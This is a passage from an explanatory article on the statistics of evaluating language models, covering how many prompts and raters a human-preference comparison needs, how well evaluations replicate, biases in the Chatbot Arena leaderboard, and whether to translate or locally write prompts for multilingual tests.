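Suppose the team also compares the models on five separate criteria. If the models are equal on all five and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Testing each criterion in eight prompt categories makes 40 tests and raises the chance to 87%. Ratings on different criteria are usually correlated, which changes these probabilities, but 40 tests of equal models still produce two false positives on average.

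The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With five criteria, each p-value would have to be below 0.01, and detecting a true 57.5% would take about 520 prompts instead of 350. Researchers can avoid the extra prompts by naming the overall comparison as the main question in advance and treating results on the criteria as clues for later studies.

Checking the result repeatedly also produces false findings. If a team tests its data at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as p is below 0.05, it will find a difference between equal models about 14% of the time. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that stays valid whenever the team stops. The test works like a series of bets. In a simple version, the team bets on B by starting with a score of 1 and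 multiplying it by 1.15 whenever B wins a prompt and by 0.85 whenever A does. It keeps a second score for bets on A.

If the models are equal, neither score grows on average, and the chance that either ever reaches 40 is at most 5%. The team can therefore check after every prompt and declare a winner when one score reaches 40. After 46 wins and 34 losses, B's score is only about 2.5. If B's true win rate is 57.5%, its score would take about 330 prompts on average to reach 40, so a close comparison still needs many prompts.

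The researchers saved much more when they ranked several models, needing only about 7–22% of the full budget. They chose which models to compare next and used a language model to predict which prompts would produce a clear preference. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) picks prompts on which the models' responses are most dissimilar. Selecting prompts in these ways can change the result, because B's win rate on the most revealing prompts may differ from its rate on ordinary ones. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to prompts that their method is more likely to pick. Lee shows that no method of choosing prompts helps much if all kinds of prompt are about equally informative.

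### Research on dividing a budget between prompts and raters

The design effect suggests that each prompt should get one rating, but several recent studies recommend ten or more. Most of these studies concern a different task, in which people label texts, for instance as toxic or harmless, and researchers test which of two models comes closer to the human labels. Each text gets K labels from people and K from each model.

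Hardly any real dataset has both many items and many ratings per item, so *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) uses an extended version of a simulator from earlier research. The simulator was fitted to existing data, including 107,620 social media comments with five toxicity ratings each. It drew model A's ratings from the same distribution as the human ratings and slightly distorted model B's. Since A was better by design, a sensitive test should have found a significant difference.

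The best split between items and ratings per item depended on how the researchers scored the models. When they measured the average distance between a model's mean rating and the human mean, more ratings per item helped, up to around 100. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item for a significant result. When they only counted the items on which model A was closer, adding items helped more than adding ratings, because small changes in the ratings rarely change which model is closer.

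Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulation to categories and tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with K between 1 and 500. They scored each model by how often its majority label matched the human majority, or by total variation, which adds up the differences between the human and model percentages for each label. The table covers the case where they mixed 30% random noise into model B's label probabilities. It shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result and the K that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

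| Dataset | Majority label: ratings | Majority label: best K | Total variation: ratings | Total variation: best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

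The number of ratings each prompt needs depends on the measure. Suppose 60% of readers prefer B's response to the message prompt and 95% prefer its response to the paint prompt. A single rating will often match the majority, which favours B both times, but showing that opinion is divided on the message and nearly unanimous on the paint takes ten or more ratings per prompt. For a majority score, extra ratings use money that could pay for new items. They also average out some of model B's noise, so its majority label is right more often and it catches up with A. The set with 12 labels is an exception, probably because a few votes spread over so many options often leave no clear majority.

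These results are weaker support for large K than they seem. At 240 ratings per item, a budget of 250 ratings covers only one tweet, which is too few to draw conclusions about tweets in general. At 120 per item, 1,000 ratings cover eight comments. Using so few items works in the simulation because A matches the human distribution on every item and B never does better, so almost any item will show the difference. Real models are each better on some prompts and worse on others. The narrowest confidence intervals for total variation also came with K between 1 and 8, far below the values that gave the lowest p-values. *Forest vs Tree* acknowledges that the researchers did not test their advice on newly collected data.

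Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, that three to five raters per item are often too few, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if researchers divide them well. They add that the best division depends on the measure. The advice to use more than ten raters suits a team that wants to capture the range of opinion, but not one that needs only an average win rate.

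Both simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) by resampling real ratings and tracking who gave them. In one dataset, all 123 raters had judged all 350 chatbot conversations. With 5,000 ratings and a majority score, p was 0.019 when the researchers drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when they used the same raters throughout. The best K for the average distance from the human ratings rose from 40 to 100, the highest value they tried.

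For the toxic comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, resampling whole batches raised the number of ratings needed for a majority score from 500 to 2,500. Some of this increase may come from similarities between the comments in a batch rather than from the raters. The best K for the majority score was still 1. The example study is structured like the chatbot dataset, with the same three people judging every prompt, so the team should resample its raters in the same way.

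In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues studied a task closer to the example, in which people judge the quality of what models write. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations from English into German and Chinese. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and three of them judged every document. The researchers then drew many smaller studies from this data and checked how often every significant difference in one study had the same direction in a second.

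For the same number of ratings, rating n documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. At least for ranking systems, translation quality varied more between documents than the raters' judgments did. Rankings were also more stable when one rater judged all the systems' translations of a document. For German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations freely. Pairwise comparison does this automatically, but a team that collects absolute ratings has to plan for it. The study compared only one and two ratings per document, and its raters were trained experts, so the result may not hold for careless or poorly briefed crowd workers.

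Together, these studies support one rating per prompt when the goal is an average or a ranking and the models' relative quality varies between prompts. A study of how opinion is divided needs many ratings per prompt. The example team wants an average win rate, so it should add prompts first. At three minutes per rating, rating 350 prompts once each would take 17.5 hours, compared with 12 hours for the current 240 ratings. The team should also divide the prompts among more than three people, since a few raters' shared taste could otherwise decide the result.

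Extra ratings make more sense when prompts are expensive, for example because each needs a professional translation. If adding a prompt costs c and each rating costs r, the variance formula gives the most efficient K:

K = √((c/r) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

When ρ is 0.5, the best number of ratings per prompt is two if a new prompt costs as much as four ratings, and three if it costs as much as nine.

### Planning a study from a pilot

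Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 decisive verdicts in a pilot, calculating the margin δ, and putting it into the sample-size formula. In Lee's example, B wins 56% of 50 verdicts, so the full study needs about 730 verdicts. But the 95% interval for that pilot runs from 42% to 70%. If the true rate is 70%, fewer than 70 verdicts would be enough, but if it is 50%, no number would be enough. A pilot this small can't reliably measure the difference, and is more useful for estimating how much raters agree, how often they call ties and how long they take.

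A team could plan its study as follows:

1. Choose the smallest difference that would affect its decision. If it would replace model A only for a win rate of at least 60%, δ is 0.10.
2. Have three raters judge about 30 pilot prompts that will not be in the final set, and estimate ρ. With so few prompts, an estimate of 0.5 could easily be off by 0.2, so the team should also try 0.3 and 0.7 in its calculations.
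3. Work out the cost of a new prompt and of a rating, choose K, and calculate N = 7.85 × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / (4δ²K). For a 60% win rate and ρ of 0.5, this gives 196 prompts with one rating each or 147 with two.
4. Check the plan by simulation, as Card and colleagues recommend. A program generates a few thousand imaginary studies with the assumed win rate and differences between prompts and raters, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often it finds the right winner.
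5. Write down the main question, the rule for ties, the reasons for excluding a rater and the point at which data collection will stop.
6. Have a second person rate about 50 of the prompts if K is 1, because single ratings can't reveal how much raters disagree.

If the plan costs too much, the team can aim to detect only larger differences or make a narrower claim. It shouldn't lower ρ or raise the expected win rate just to fit the budget.

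### What a team with 100 prompts may claim

With 100 single-rated prompts, a study has 80% power only if the true win rate is at least 64%. Suppose model B wins 57. The team can report that raters preferred B on 57 of the 100 prompts. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 67%, so the team can also report that B's true win rate on similar prompts is unlikely to be much above two thirds. It cannot claim that B is better, which would take at least 61 wins.

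The team also cannot claim that the models are equally good. As Lee points out, failing to find a difference often just means that the study was too small. To show that the true rate lies between 45% and 55%, the team needs the whole confidence interval to fit inside that range, which takes at least 385 prompts even if the result is exactly 50%.

A more limited claim may be enough. If B is cheaper to run, the team might decide beforehand to adopt it as long as its true win rate is above 45%. 57 wins would support that decision, because the entire interval is above 45%. A set of 100 prompts can also reveal frequent failures. If raters find none of B's 100 responses unacceptable, the team can be 95% confident that B fails on no more than about 3% of similar prompts.

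## Whether a repeat of the study gives the same result

If the team repeated the example study with 80 new prompts, model B probably wouldn't win exactly 46 of them again. Chance affects both results, so after a first win rate of 57.5%, the second could easily fall between about 42% and 73%. A repeat that gives 50% would therefore not contradict the first study.

The team should decide in advance what a repeat is supposed to confirm. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites a distinction between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. In the example, the value is 57.5%, the finding is that B won more prompts than A, and the conclusion might be that the team should switch to B. A repeat that gives 55% has a different value but supports the same finding.

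### Same ratings, new raters or a later date

The easiest way to repeat the study is to analyse the same ratings again. This can expose a calculation error or a result that depends on how ties are counted, but not a problem with the raters. Collecting new ratings of the same responses from other people shows whether the result depended on who was rating. Repeating the study months later can also show whether people's standards have changed.

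Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated part of a fact-checking study in the first two ways. The original raters had ranked three explanations of why a claim was true or false, from 1 (best), according to how well they covered the important points. People wrote one of the explanations and models produced the other two. Loakman and Lin recalculated the average ranks from the original ratings of 40 claims, then paid three new raters to rank the same explanations.

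| | Written by people | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Original ratings, 40 claims only | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.88 |
| New raters, same 40 claims | 1.58 | 1.83 | 2.03 |

The order was the same every time, although one of the new raters put the first model ahead of the human writers. The ranks of individual explanations were less stable, with a correlation of only 0.54 between the old and new raters' averages. The repeat supports the overall order well, but not the rank of any single explanation.

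### Details that papers leave out

To repeat a study with new raters, researchers need to know what the first raters saw and were told. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, found that papers on language technology rarely include enough of this information. They searched a leading conference and journal and found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned human evaluation and participants. They excluded 61, some because a repeat would need doctors or cost more than $2,000. Fewer than 5% of the other 116 could be repeated from public information alone, and 59 did not make clear how many people had taken part.

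For each of the 116 papers, the researchers then emailed the authors. They received replies for 39%, and enough material to continue for only 20 papers. Authors who couldn't help had most often done the work in a post they had since left, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. After further rounds of questions, the researchers had full details of 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116. They chose six experiments to rerun and found flaws or errors in five while preparing. They did not name the papers, so readers can't judge how serious the flaws were.

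The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a form meant to prevent such gaps. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) describes the current version, which has five sections.

| Section | What authors record |
|---|---|
| Paper and resources | The report, the particular experiment, where to find its materials, and contact details |
| Systems | The type of input and output, the task, and the languages |
| Responses, raters and design | How many responses per system and how the authors chose them; statistical power; the number of raters, their expertise, recruitment, payment and training, and whether they knew or were the authors; preregistration; quality checks; the screen raters saw; time limits and working conditions |
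| Each quality criterion | Its name and definition; whether it concerns form or content; whether raters judged responses absolutely or against each other; the possible answers; how the authors processed them; agreement between raters and of raters with themselves |
| Ethics | The study's ethical implications |

Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before the experiment, as part of a public plan. Completing it takes time, especially at first, but it forces a team to settle details it might otherwise leave to chance. The form's questions about systems are too general for a study of language models, so the example team should also record the exact model versions and the temperature. It should keep all 160 responses too, because nobody can generate them again if a developer withdraws a model.

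### The ReproNLP reruns

ReproNLP was a series of coordinated efforts to rerun published evaluations. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports on its fifth and probably last round. The organisers offered 21 experiments, each covering one quality criterion on one set of texts, and chose them for a balanced mix of features such as number of raters and task difficulty. The original authors agreed to take part and supplied their materials. Labs completed eight reruns of six experiments, all in English, without contacting the original authors or one another. If a detail was unclear, the organisers agreed on a solution that every lab rerunning that experiment used.

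The main measure of closeness was CV*, a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples. *RecourseBench* (2026) gives the formula, here multiplied by 100:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s\* / |m|

For n studies, m is the average of their scores and s\* is the standard deviation with a correction for small n. With two studies, CV\* is almost exactly the difference between the scores as a percentage of their average. In one experiment, readability on a 1–5 scale fell from 4.71 to 3.85. Shifting the scale to start at 0 gives scores of 3.71 and 2.85, which differ by 0.86 and average 3.28, so CV\* is 26. Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, those up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor. They also counted how many pairs of systems stayed in the same order.

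| What raters judged | Raters, original / rerun | CV* | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of four summaries | 7 / 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the source | Unknown / 120 in each of two | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both reruns |
| Readability of questions and answers, 1–5 | 5 / 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| How well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning, 0–100 | 6 / 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
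| Which of two summaries was better overall | 4 / 4 in each of two | 33.9 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Whether a definition of a scientific term had an error | 2 / 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

In the rerun, 29 of 41 pairs kept their order. Nine of the 12 reversals came from the rewritten sentences, where four of the six systems had originally scored within 1.5 points of one another and could easily change places. Near ties don't explain every reversal, though, because the system with the highest original score (90) had the lowest in the rerun (46).

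CV* can be worse for a rerun that keeps the order of the systems than for one that reverses it. Of the two reruns that compared two summaries, the one that confirmed the original winner had a CV* of 43 against the original, while the one that reversed the result had 23. If model B won 52% of the example's prompts the first time and 48% the second, CV* would be 8, which counts as good, even though the winner had changed. A team choosing between models should look at the order first, while CV* matters more for a claim about a level of quality.

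Across 26 experiments from 2023 to 2025, those with more raters and only a few possible answers usually gave closer results when repeated. Comparisons had an average CV* of 16, against 23 for direct ratings. The two experiments whose results differed most asked raters to count things. These patterns favour the simple pairwise question in the example, but the experiments differed from one another in many ways, and none of the six from 2025 involved open requests to an assistant.

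The 2025 round also used language models as a "sanity check" when human studies contradicted each other. The organisers gave several models the original raters' instructions, used as many models per item as there had been people, and combined their answers in the same way. For the definitions, the models ranked all three systems in the original order. For the two summaries, their results supported the original study and the rerun that agreed with it. For the rewritten sentences, the models ordered 10 of 15 pairs as the original had and 9 of 15 as the rerun had, which did not resolve the contradiction.

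Belz and colleagues take strong agreement between the models and one side as evidence that this side is closer to the truth, but not that the other lab made mistakes. The evidence is weak for the summaries, since a coin toss would agree with the original half the time. The reasoning also risks being circular, because researchers use human ratings to test model judges, so a model judge can't settle which human ratings to trust.

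### When raters' standards change

Chatbot Arena provides evidence about later repeats, because the public has judged some of the same models there over many months. Visitors learn the models' names only after they vote. LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, turned the votes into a widely cited leaderboard.

Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only models that should not have changed: dated versions that developers had published as fixed, and models with a single set of downloadable weights. They excluded names such as "gemini-pro", which could refer to a newer model the next month. They compared votes on each pair of models only with earlier and later votes on the same pair.

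The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the 14 pairs of models that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose for every pair, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one model or the other, while ties stayed about as common.

The comparisons were stable in 2024, when voters cast 92% of the votes. Among people who picked a winner, the share who picked the stronger model had a trend of 0.00 points a month, and the 95% interval for its total change that year runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points. Rejections rose by about 14 points in the same year. The comparisons were less stable in 2023, and the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points during the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of models.

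Harder prompts, changes in how companies ran the models, or a redesign of the website could also have caused more rejections. Chen and colleagues tested each explanation and then followed individual voters.

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" votes, points a month |
|---|---|
| All pairs of unchanged models | 1.71 |
| The same, adjusted for the prompt's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
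| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Only periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter, over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise also appears within individual voters, so a change in who votes can't fully explain it. Voters who joined later were also harsher, even on their first recorded vote. Voters were not harsher right after seeing a strong model, so the change seems to come from longer experience. Chen and colleagues suggest that people raise their standards as AI in general improves. By their estimate, a typical Arena model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes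 across the site had barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

This explanation is convincing but unproven. The log identifies voters by network address, which several people can share, and doesn't record the text of their prompts or what other AI they had used. The same voter may also learn to ask harder questions in ways that the difficulty labels don't capture. The researchers calculate that missing features of this kind could explain the whole rise only if prompts affected the votes about twelve times as much as the recorded features do. That remains possible, because the recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes.

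The proposed remedy is to keep some unchanged models in the evaluation as a reference. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models. For each model, they estimated each month's rise from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that rise from the model's results. This correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without it, 17 of the 18 models would have appeared to get significantly worse.

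A small team can reuse fixed responses instead of fixed models, which also keeps the prompts the same. Suppose raters accepted 85% of model A's 80 responses. A year later, the team mixes those responses with a new model's, and raters accept 77% of the old ones and 80% of the new ones. The raters have become about 8 points stricter, so the new model's 80% corresponds to roughly 88% by the old standard. Without the old responses, the team would have concluded that the new model was worse than A.

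### How few votes can change a leaderboard

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how much a leaderboard depends on a few votes. They estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two neighbouring models' Bradley–Terry scores, then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the whole ranking to confirm any change.

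In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another in first place. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Removing three votes changed the top five. Changing first place took removing 18 of 10,501 votes on a leaderboard for web design, and 61 of 24,469 on one for models that search the web. The ranking from human votes on MT-Bench was much more robust, as 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) had to be removed to change first place.

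Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench benefits from expert raters and carefully written prompts. This may be true, but MT-Bench also compared only six models, and first place is harder to overturn when second place is far behind. Their own test on professional basketball supports this caution, because removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team even though nobody doubts who won those games.

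The 0.003% is a worst case, since the method looks for the votes that most affect the ranking, so it doesn't mean that two careless visitors would normally decide the order. It does show that the top two models were practically tied, because chance alone would shift a count of this size by far more than two votes. A high percentage doesn't make a result reliable either. In the example, the team would have to remove 13 of B's 46 wins, or 16% of all prompts, to put A ahead, yet B's lead could still be due to chance.

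### Private testing and unequal sampling

Even with many votes, a leaderboard can mislead if developers choose which scores to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million Arena comparisons and 243 models. They found that some companies could test several versions of a model under anonymous labels and publish only the best one's score. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.

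To measure the advantage of publishing only the best of several scores, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of two identical copies of a Cohere model on Chatbot Arena. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena (the platform's later name), objects that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but publishing only the higher score lets this noise inflate the result. With margins of about 21 points either way, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

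LMArena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It says the advantage shrinks as new votes arrive after release, and that helping developers find the version people like best is good. Both points are reasonable, but neither justifies treating the first published score as unbiased. LMArena also denies secret favouritism, saying its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer.

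Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some models more often than others. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Developers whose models appear more often get more user prompts to learn from. In one experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that this test uses a model judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much on the Arena itself. The company says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

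LMArena and the study mostly agree on the share of open models. LMArena puts it at 40.9%, and the study's figures add up to 38.6%, with 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with downloadable weights. LMArena had accused the researchers of reporting only 8.8%. The study's complaint about removed models was harder for LMArena to answer. The site had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. When removals break the links between old and new models, Bradley–Terry scores can become less reliable.

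The platform, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. In its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena promises a public list of retired models. If a model collected votes before its release, its score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also adjusts its calculations for how often it shows each model, and has kept a public log of changes in method since July 2025. It has not adopted the critics' most important proposals, which were to publish every private score and set a fixed limit on private versions. Developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model.

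The same bias can occur in a small study. Suppose the team tries five versions of model B, each on a different set of 80 prompts, and all five are as good as model A. The highest of the five win rates will still be about 56.5% on average, almost the same as the 57.5% in the example. The team should therefore retest its chosen version on new prompts and report only that second result as B's win rate.

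## Deciding whether to translate prompts or write new ones

To find out whether model B's lead holds in Spanish, the example team could translate its 80 English prompts as faithfully as possible. It could also localise them by changing names, units, customs or facts to suit Spanish readers, or ask native speakers to write new prompts.

| Route | What stays comparable with English | What it leaves out | What it costs |
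|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The content of each prompt | Subjects that only Spanish speakers would ask about | Translating and checking |
| Translation and localisation | The type of task and roughly its difficulty | Most local subjects, and an exact match with the English | Translating and checking, new reference answers, and a separate version for each country |
| New prompts | The number of prompts and the mix of categories | Any prompt-by-prompt comparison with English | Writing, reviewing and reference answers from scratch |

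A faithful translation of the paint prompt keeps the feet and gallons. A localiser could instead describe a room of 4 by 5 metres with a 2.5-metre ceiling, and paint that covers 10 square metres per litre and is sold in 4-litre tins. Two coats take 9 litres, or 2.25 tins, so the buyer needs three. The model still has to find the area of the walls, double it and round up, though the numbers are easier. A Spanish speaker writing a new prompt might not ask about paint.

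Translation is becoming cheaper, and *Recovered in Translation* (2026) presents a fully automated method for translating test sets. Writing new prompts still takes time from people who know the country. Rating costs the same for all three options.

### Evidence for locally written tests

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* whether a translated test can miss a difference that one written in the target language would detect. They trained the same models on two kinds of data in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The first came from Aya, a year-long project in which volunteers wrote requests and answers in their own languages. The second was machine-translated from Aya's English data. The table shows the results for one mid-sized model, with two figures for translated training data because they used two translation systems.

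| Test | Written in | Native training data | Translated training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU, multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams | Chinese | 72.3 | 68.4 and 67.6 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | English, then translated | 50.2 | 49.6 and 49.8 |
| XQuAD, written answers to questions about a text | English, then translated | 34.9 | 24.9 and 22.0 |

The translated multiple-choice test didn't show a difference that appeared on the Chinese one. The biggest difference appeared on XQuAD, which is also translated but requires the model to write its answer instead of picking from a list, so the form of the answer mattered as well as the origin of the questions. On open questions, the researchers found a large gap with translated questions when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and none with questions written in the test language. Writing questions in the test language therefore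 doesn't guarantee a more sensitive test.

The most quoted figures in favour of local tests come from *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, a review of 2,024 papers with multilingual test sets. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked 30 models by their scores on each of several tests, including the machine-translated MMLU and Cohere's *Global MMLU*, a human-checked version in 42 languages. They then compared each ranking with the same models' order on Chatbot Arena, based on ratings for the matching language as of December 30, 2024. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

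| Test | Content | Written in | Chinese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | School mathematics | English | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ARC | Science questions | English | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| CMMLU | Chinese exams | Chinese | 0.68 | – |
| Global MMLU | 57 subjects | English | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | The same 57 subjects | English | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| XQuAD | Questions about a text | English | 0.11 | 0.23 |

Wu and colleagues conclude from CMMLU's correlation of 0.68 that local tests match local preferences better than translated ones, but CMMLU is only one test, written in one language, Chinese. With only 30 models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.85 for CMMLU and 0.1 to 0.7 for the translated MMLU. Because both correlations cover the same models, a direct test of the difference would be more precise than comparing these intervals, but the review doesn't report one.

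The subject of a test also seems to matter more than where its questions come from. Translated mathematics and science questions matched Chinese users' preferences better than the Chinese exams did. The quality of the translation mattered very little. Global MMLU's correlations were at most 0.03 higher than those of the machine-translated version in any of the five languages Wu and colleagues tested, though they take the difference as a sign that good translation is important.

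CMMLU's questions come from real Chinese exams and are not adapted from English, although the review calls it a "localized" test. The result therefore can't show whether localising a translated set would help.

### SeaExam and SeaBench

Evidence closer to the example comes from Southeast Asia. In *SeaExam and SeaBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built two local test sets in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. SeaExam has 5,451 multiple-choice questions from school exams. SeaBench has 100 open requests per language, each with a follow-up and a reference answer. Professional linguists wrote most of the requests from scratch, guided by the categories of MT-Bench, and added categories for safety and everyday life. The everyday questions came unchanged from popular local forums.

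Prompts newly written in a language can cover local topics that translated prompts miss. One Vietnamese prompt asks for instructions for a Vietnamese coffee filter and then for a French press, and a Thai prompt asks when Ramkhamhaeng University admits new students. Few people writing prompts in California would think of either. The Vietnamese translation of MT-Bench instead includes a prompt about Hawaii.

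The researchers also had MT-Bench translated twice, once by Google Translate and once by professional linguists. They tested nine models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o graded every response from 1 to 10. The table gives average scores for the six best models. The other three scored below 4.4 on every set.

| Model | SeaBench | MT-Bench, machine translation | MT-Bench, professional translation |
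|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.82 | 7.53 | 7.43 |
| SeaLLMs v3 7B | 6.57 | 6.34 | 6.26 |
| SEA-LION v2 8B | 6.14 | 5.17 | 5.26 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.46 |
| GLM-4 9B | 6.09 | 5.71 | 5.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.81 | 5.51 | 5.56 |

No model's average differed by more than 0.23 points between the two translations, and the top six finished in the same order. Chen and colleagues found similar results for MMLU in Spanish and Chinese, with scores on the human and machine translations differing by at most 1.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that machine translation can preserve a ranking in languages that translation systems handle well, although a mistranslation can still ruin an individual prompt.

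Local prompts made a bigger difference. SEA-LION, a model adapted to Southeast Asian languages, scored almost the same as Qwen2 on SeaBench's local prompts but 1.2 points lower on both translations. A company choosing between them for customers in the region would see Qwen2 as the clear winner if it tested only on translated prompts.

The experiment can't show why this happened. SEA-LION may have learned more about the region, or it may do well on the two categories that MT-Bench lacks. Liu and colleagues point out that the models' scores were 8.7% more spread out on SeaBench than on the translated set. A wider spread makes models easier to tell apart, but it doesn't prove that users care about the differences. Several of the researchers had helped build SeaLLMs, which moved from third place on the translated set to second on SeaBench.

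### The case for translation

Translation keeps the subject of each prompt the same. Suppose model B wins on 58% of the English prompts and 48% of a newly written Spanish set. B may be weaker in Spanish, but the Spanish writers may also have asked for things that B does badly in any language. A translated set largely rules out the second explanation.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, make this objection to INCLUDE, a test built from local questions in many languages. If the German questions are about driving licences and the French ones are not, a difference in scores may come from the topic rather than the language.

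People also ask for similar kinds of help in different languages. Wu and colleagues had a model sort 10,000 user requests in each of six languages, including English and Spanish. Writing tasks were the most common in all six, making up 30–45% of requests. This supports reusing the categories from an English set, though people who want help with a letter may need very different letters. The requests came from Chatbot Arena and another research collection, so they may not represent ordinary users.

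There is often no local set to use, either. Chen and colleagues couldn't find a natively written test of general knowledge even in Spanish. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, estimate that fewer than 30 of the world's 7,000 languages have comprehensive test sets that don't rely on machine translation.

Machine translation can extend test sets to many more languages. Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, machine-translated test data for four tasks into 198 languages and tested three multilingual models on the results. They found that the usual selection of test languages leads researchers to overestimate how well models handle low-resource languages, which have little digital text. A model that performs adequately in the few low-resource languages with existing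 test data may do much worse in the others.

The size of that overestimate is hard to measure because translation systems also struggle with low-resource languages. A model can score low because it doesn't understand the language or because the translated question makes no sense. Translation errors are much less of a problem for Spanish, so the example team can rely on translated prompts more than a team working in Quechua could.

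### Marking culturally dependent questions

A translated set can still favour people and models that know the culture it came from. For example, a question about US law still requires knowledge of US law when it is asked in Spanish. Global MMLU labels the questions that depend on knowledge of a particular culture or region, so researchers can score them separately from the rest. If a model ranks several places lower on the culturally dependent questions than on the rest, its overall rank reflects its knowledge of that culture as much as its skill in the language.

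The example team can label its prompts in the same way before translating them. It would mark the Thanksgiving toast as culturally dependent and leave the message to a friend unmarked. It would need separate labels for units in the paint prompt and spelling in the letter W prompt.

Separate results for labelled prompts would be very imprecise in a set this small. If 20 of the 80 prompts are labelled, the 95% interval for B's win rate on them extends about 22 percentage points either way. The labels are more useful for deciding which prompts to drop or localise. They can't fill gaps in the set, however, because removing every prompt about the United States makes the set more neutral but adds no questions about Spain.

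### Translation ability as a stand-in

Two proposals from 2026 avoid the choice between local and translated prompts by testing how well a model translates. The reasoning is that a model has to understand a language and write it well to translate it, so a model that translates well should also do well on other tasks in that language.

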